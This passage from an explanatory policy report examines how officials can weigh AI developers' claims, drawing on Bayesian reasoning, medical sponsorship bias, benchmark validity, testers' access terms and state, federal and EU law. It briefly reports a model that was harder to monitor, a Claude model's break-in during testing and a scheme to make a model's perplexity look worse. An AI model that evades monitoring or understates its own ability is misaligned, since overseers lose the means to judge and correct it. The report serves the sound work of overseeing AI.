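For most common shapes of F, including the bell curve, this ratio rises as G falls. Suppose F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), a standard S-shaped curve, and v is 2. A developer that gains 2 from a statement makes it 88% of the time if it is true and 50% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 1.8. A developer that loses 2 makes it 12% of the time if it is true and 1.8% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 6.6. A reader who was 20% confident that the statement was true would become 31% confident if it benefits the developer and 62% confident if it harms the developer.

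A developer's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the developer's own interests. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models therefore deserves more weight than its statement that Astra was its most aligned model. But a developer that knows this rule can make small, harmless admissions to gain trust for a larger claim, so an official should give extra weight to the admission itself, not to the rest of the document.

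Warnings of danger are harder to classify because they can attract customers while alarming officials. Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", according to Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). Ding, a finance researcher at Renmin University of China, built a mathematical model of such warnings. In the model, a developer with proof of a hazard decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders make repairs, but it also suggests to a competitor that the developer is ahead, so the competitor may speed up its research.

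The most advanced developers have the most to lose from a faster competitor, so they keep quiet more often. Suppose that 60% of developers with proof of a hazard are advanced, and that advanced developers publish a warning 20% of the time and the others 30% of the time. These figures fit the model's equations. Of every 100 developers with proof, 12 advanced developers and 12 others publish a warning, so a developer that publishes one has a 50% chance of being advanced, not 60%. A reader should accept the proven hazard in full but somewhat discount what the warning implies about the developer's progress.

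Haotian Ding also shows when an official can take a developer's warning as a sign that publishing it made an accident less likely. Let σ be the amount by which repairs reduce the chance of a shared accident, d the amount by which a hurried competitor increases it, and x the chance that the competitor hurries. A developer whose only reward is avoiding the accident will speak only if σ is greater than dx. If it also receives money or prestige for speaking, it may speak even when σ is smaller than dx.

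Anthropic gained prestige from its warning about Mythos Preview, so officials could not draw this conclusion from the warning alone. The model also depends on readers being able to verify the hazard, but in April outsiders could check few of the flaws Anthropic had found.

### What medicine has learned about company-funded trials

Researchers in medicine have compared hundreds of company-funded studies with independent ones. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. The figures below are risk ratios, so 1.27 means that a favourable result was 27% more likely in a company-funded study.

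| Outcome | Company-funded studies compared with others (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

The evidence is best for the first row, where Lundh and colleagues rated its quality as moderate. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, found a similar ratio of 1.24. The interval for harms is so wide that it includes differences in either direction.

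Company-funded studies had better blinding than other studies, which means hiding from participants or researchers who is receiving which treatment, and did about as well on the other standard checks for bias. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks could not explain why results tended to favour sponsors. An official who finds no technical mistake in a developer's system card should not assume that it gives a balanced picture.

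How far to discount a sponsored result depends on why sponsored studies are more often favourable, which these figures do not show. Suppose that half of all products work, and that independent studies are favourable for 80% of those that do and 20% of those that do not. Half of these studies are then favourable, and a favourable result is four times as likely for a product that works as for one that does not (a likelihood ratio of 4). If company-funded studies are 27% more likely to be favourable, 63.5% of them will be. If all the extra favourable results come from products that do not work, companies report success for 47% of those products, and the ratio falls to 1.7. But companies might simply choose better products to test, in which case the ratio would still be 4.

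Company funding can bias a result in several ways, some of which have close equivalents in AI. *Negative pressure wound therapy* examines a treatment for which one manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the trials. It lists problems such as poor choices of comparison, selective reporting, and limits on publication and data sharing. Similarly, AI developers can compare a new model with a competitor's old one, leave out weak benchmarks or redact an outside review. They can also draw conclusions stronger than their results justify. The Cochrane review found that sponsors did this more often than other researchers.

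Medicine has safeguards that AI mostly lacks. Many trials must be publicly registered, which makes missing results easier to notice. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found full protocols, the detailed plans for a trial, for 359 of 409 industry-sponsored trials. Even so, 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor, compared with about 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a public protocol were no less likely to favour the sponsor. These trials were among the most cited in medicine, so they probably include more successes than usual.

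Outsiders can often repeat an AI benchmark within days of a model's release, whereas repeating a drug trial may take years. But a developer can change its model after the test, while a drug's formula stays the same. A drug company also almost always wants its product to look safe, whereas an AI developer may gain from making its model look dangerous.

### Three questions from Stanford

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. According to the guide, claims about abstract qualities such as intelligence need much more evidence than claims about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic.

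Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that a developer might make after a high score.

| Claim | Does a high GPQA score support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly |
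| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only with more evidence, such as other subjects and open-ended questions |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Largely not |

The guide suggests checking five kinds of validity to decide whether a test matches a claim. An official should ask whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the intended quality and applies in other settings. The official should also ask what consequences using the test has, such as whether its results put some groups at a disadvantage. Salaudeen and colleagues call their scoring of GPQA subjective, so another expert might score it more or less strictly.

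A claim can be true even if the test cited for it measures something else. The guide warns that solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems would not establish that a model reasons like an expert mathematician. That was good advice in 2025, but the theorems AI systems have proved since then are much better evidence of such reasoning than any Olympiad score.

The three questions also apply to reassuring claims. If a developer says that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, an official should ask which tasks the testers tried and how hard they tried. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a poor benchmark could lead to a false sense of security or to unnecessary restrictions on safe systems.

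### The cost of ignoring a true warning

An official who discounts developers' claims too much will ignore some true warnings. If the Treasury had dismissed Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview as marketing, banks would have had less time to prepare for hacking abilities that AISI soon confirmed.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured what people lose by relying too little on good AI systems. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or choose one of ten AI systems, some of them bad, to decide for them. Even when participants could see full information about every system, they handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have by always delegating.

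Participants who had no information about quality also misjudged how suspicious to be, using AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad ones were common. The participants were choosing a tool for a small task, so the 20% loss does not carry over to officials judging a warning. But the experiment shows that more disclosure may not correct excessive caution.

Ignoring warnings can also make them rarer. In Haotian Ding's model, developers give warnings partly because they prompt defenders to make repairs. When a competitor speeds up after some warnings but not all, the number of warnings is proportional to the developer's benefit from giving them. If officials' disbelief halved that benefit, developers would give half as many warnings.

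How strongly an official needs to believe a warning before acting on it depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of acting on a false warning, M the loss from ignoring a true one, and p the official's belief that the warning is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring the warning has an expected cost of pM. The official should act if:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

In the illustration below, each response would prevent a loss of 100 if the warning were true.

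| Response | Cost if the warning is false | Act if belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| Tell banks to update their software early | 1 | 1% |
| Delay the model for a month of tests | 10 | 9% |
| Ban the model permanently | 150 | 60% |

In the worked example, the official believed the claim at 20% before the announcement, 37% after it and 84% after the independent test. The first two responses are worthwhile at all three levels of belief, so the official can choose them without first deciding how honest the developer is. A permanent ban becomes worthwhile only after the independent test, because an official who starts at 20% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 6 to justify it, and the announcement provides only 2.4.

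The delay has a much lower threshold than the ban because the official can end it if the tests find nothing. But delays also do harm, and in this illustration ten needless ones would do as much harm as ignoring one true warning. An official should also consider whether the harm is reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Waiting for better evidence about an open-weight model is therefore safer before release than after.

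## Who can check developers' claims, and on what terms?

Several organisations can test developers' claims, but nearly all of them need the developer's permission to do so before a model's release. New laws punish false statements and require incident reports, but few require anyone to run a test. An independent result is worth more than an announcement only if the tester was free to publish an unfavourable one, so officials need to know each tester's terms.

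| Checker | Who pays | Who grants access | What it may publish | Can the developer redact or refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | Its own reports, without dangerous details | It can refuse access. The agreements are not public |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | The developer, by agreement, except for open-weight models | Whatever the administration allows | It can refuse access |
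| METR | Donors, though developers give it free use of models | The developer | For reviews of confidential material, what the developer clears | Both |
| Epoch AI | Grants, donations and commissions, including one from OpenAI | Nobody, once a model is on sale | Whatever it finds | Neither, for a model already on sale |
| Commercial auditors | Usually the developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Usually both |

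METR gets closest to a developer's own records, but it needs the developer's consent to publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Epoch AI can buy access to a public model like any other customer and publish what it likes, but by then officials have usually heard the developer's account. Despite its freedom to publish, Epoch AI also had a conflict of interest over FrontierMath, which OpenAI had paid for.

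AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Even so, British testers reported a break-in by a Claude model that was not among the four Anthropic disclosed.

Commercial testers can have less visible ties to developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, has written a chemistry benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models. Meta, whose models the benchmark could measure, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may still be good, but officials should know about Meta's stake when they use it.

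### The government stops publishing

CAISI had good access to American models by May 2026. It had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce secretary's directives, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the agreements cover tests before and after release.

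CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Executive Gov reported that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions help because a tester who sees only a refusal to help with a weapon cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. But the public never gets these versions, so officials also need tests with the safeguards on.

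On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI would go on testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier, and there is no sign that it wanted the pause.

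Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's part in the new scheme but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

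The pause did not cover everything. Three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI published its findings on an open-weight Chinese model in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It also found that the model's safeguards let it help build software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

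CAISI did not need permission to test an open-weight model. Its report addresses Budd's point about China but not his wider request. If the pause has held for American models, the public can read the government's test results for Chinese systems but not for the systems most Americans use.

CAISI has since replaced "AI" in its name with "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. According to its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to lead unclassified evaluations. The order's tests of hacking ability are classified, so the public cannot expect to see many of the results.

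The White House has also kept its rules for vetting new models private. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies invited to take part would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

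The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A records request and lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

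### Withholding details or withholding findings

There are good security reasons to keep tests secret. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain some of the steps for making one. Developers could also train their models on leaked tasks, and an attacker could use a full list of what the government checks to work out what it does not check. Forlini notes, however, that the White House had not made clear whether national security was its reason for secrecy.

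In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that officials should hide anything that would help someone launch a cyberattack, but argues that "specific, targeted restrictions" can do this. He sees no danger in publishing the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

In September, a coalition of 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, made the same distinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some portions of the framework may have to stay confidential, but asks for the public release of its standards, requirements and structure. The coalition adds that showing the rules only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a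 disadvantage.

Testers have already published findings without dangerous details. AISI reported how often Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, but did not publish the attacks. CAISI gave DeepSeek's scores on benchmarks whose questions it kept private. In late 2024, CAISI, then under an earlier name, published tests it had run jointly with AISI on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

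The reply is weaker for exact thresholds. If developers knew which score made a model "covered", one could tune a model to fall just below it. That risk would justify withholding the number, but not the whole framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not have to accept AI's most important outputs on "institutional faith". Secret government tests would still require such faith, in officials as well as developers. They are better than no tests, because the officials who act on the results can see the evidence. But a member of Congress or an outside researcher who hears that a model passed cannot tell whether the test was hard.

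### A finding too dangerous to publish

Sometimes it is dangerous to disclose even the finding itself. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. Even naming the affected method could tell attackers where to look.

The NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks,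 and saw no immediate threat to the public.

Officials cannot wait for a public review of these claims, because they may have to decide soon whether to replace encryption across government, which takes years, or to move the most sensitive records first. Anyone outside the small group with access has to trust that the weaknesses are real and not yet dangerous.

A developer could prove that it can break an encryption system without revealing its method. An outsider could encrypt a random 128-bit number with the system and ask the developer to recover it. The chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 3 × 10^38, so a success would leave almost no doubt. But this test works only if the attack is practical, and the companies' reassurance suggests that it may not be. In that case, the developer could still break a deliberately weakened version of the system, though that would prove less about the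 full one.

A reassurance that encryption is still secure can't be demonstrated in the same way, because one group's failure to break it today does not show that nobody else can. The NSA has the expertise to judge, but it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and the second job gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses quiet. NIST, which sets federal encryption standards, could give officials a second opinion.

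The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing why, argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She opposed slowing the research because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If that is right, secrecy gives defenders a limited head start, which officials should use to make repairs.

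### When staff talk to evaluators

Evaluators such as METR also depend on what employees tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI has made the terms of those conversations look uncertain. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

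The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have assigned Korbak to work with METR and also had rules about what to share and how. An outsider would need to see the written policy and the messages to know whether the researchers broke those rules, and whether OpenAI enforced them as strictly when the information was flattering.

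Whoever is right, employees who don't know which answers could get them fired will say less, and an evaluator can't easily tell a cautious employee from one with nothing to report. METR's study of Anthropic used about fifteen interviews, so a few guarded answers could have changed what METR learned. A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing with the evaluator beforehand on what staff may discuss, and by promising not to punish honest answers within those limits.

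California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Private evaluators such as METR are not on its list of recipients.

### Who chooses the measure

A developer can also shape the result by choosing what everyone measures. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) attributes the idea to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

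A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N be the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure has some appeal because a computer can calculate it without human graders, and it falls fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power.

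Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model without breaking the agreement.

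The gaming would also be unusual, because a developer near a limit wants its model to look worse. Suppose it mixed the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A token that had a 25% probability would now have about 12.5%, so a perplexity of 4 would become about 8. The model's most likely token would stay the same, and the developer could remove the random guesses whenever it used the model. An evaluator with full access might catch this, but one given only the final figure would not.

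Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens, so figures from two developers may not be comparable. An outside body could fix much of this by testing every model on the same undisclosed texts and scoring its predictions per character rather than per token.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, and OpenAI may have proposed a measure that suits its own models. But officials don't have to decide whom to trust, because an evaluator could measure several models before and after reinforcement learning and check whether perplexity had kept pace with the models' ability to write software or plan an attack.

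### What the law adds

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

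The ban covers claims about catastrophe, so it would not apply to an inflated mathematics score or a staged product video. It might not cover even a claim about danger if the claim misleads through emphasis. Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research would be a hard case, because the company's private central estimate was just below a doubling.

SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports drops to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are useful because the public cannot test those models, but the developers write them, and outsiders cannot obtain them under the state's public-records law.

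New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also publish safety frameworks, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither state's reporting rule requires developers to look for incidents.

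Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework could approve a company whose framework relies on weak tests.

At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

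The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards, so an auditor may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

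Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model with systemic risk or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access to the model and its source code. Developers must also evaluate these models themselves, including by simulated attacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, after months of talks over access to Mythos. They are also harder to apply to a model that a developer keeps for internal use, because the Act mainly covers models on the European market.

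Securities law covers a wider range of claims, but only those that matter to investors. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can recover losses if the company's filing was materially misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The banks selling the shares are also liable unless they investigated reasonably, so they have a reason to question a developer before the sale. They will ask about dangers that could reduce profits, which may not include all those that could hurt the public.

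| Rule | Does anyone test the claim? | What can a false claim cost? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, independent auditors from 2028 | Depends on the violation |
| White House accord | Yes, auditors the company chooses | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission decides to | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
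| US Securities Act | Partly, through the banks' own checks | Investors' losses |

The California and New York penalties are small for companies this large. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than either state's fine, but a developer faces neither unless someone discovers the falsehood. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $100,000. A regular outside test that raised the chance to 50% would deter as much as multiplying the fine by five.

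Secret government reviews could weaken these penalties. Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if such a review had approved its model. The developer could argue that it reasonably relied on the review, and a court would struggle to judge that argument without knowing what the government had tested.
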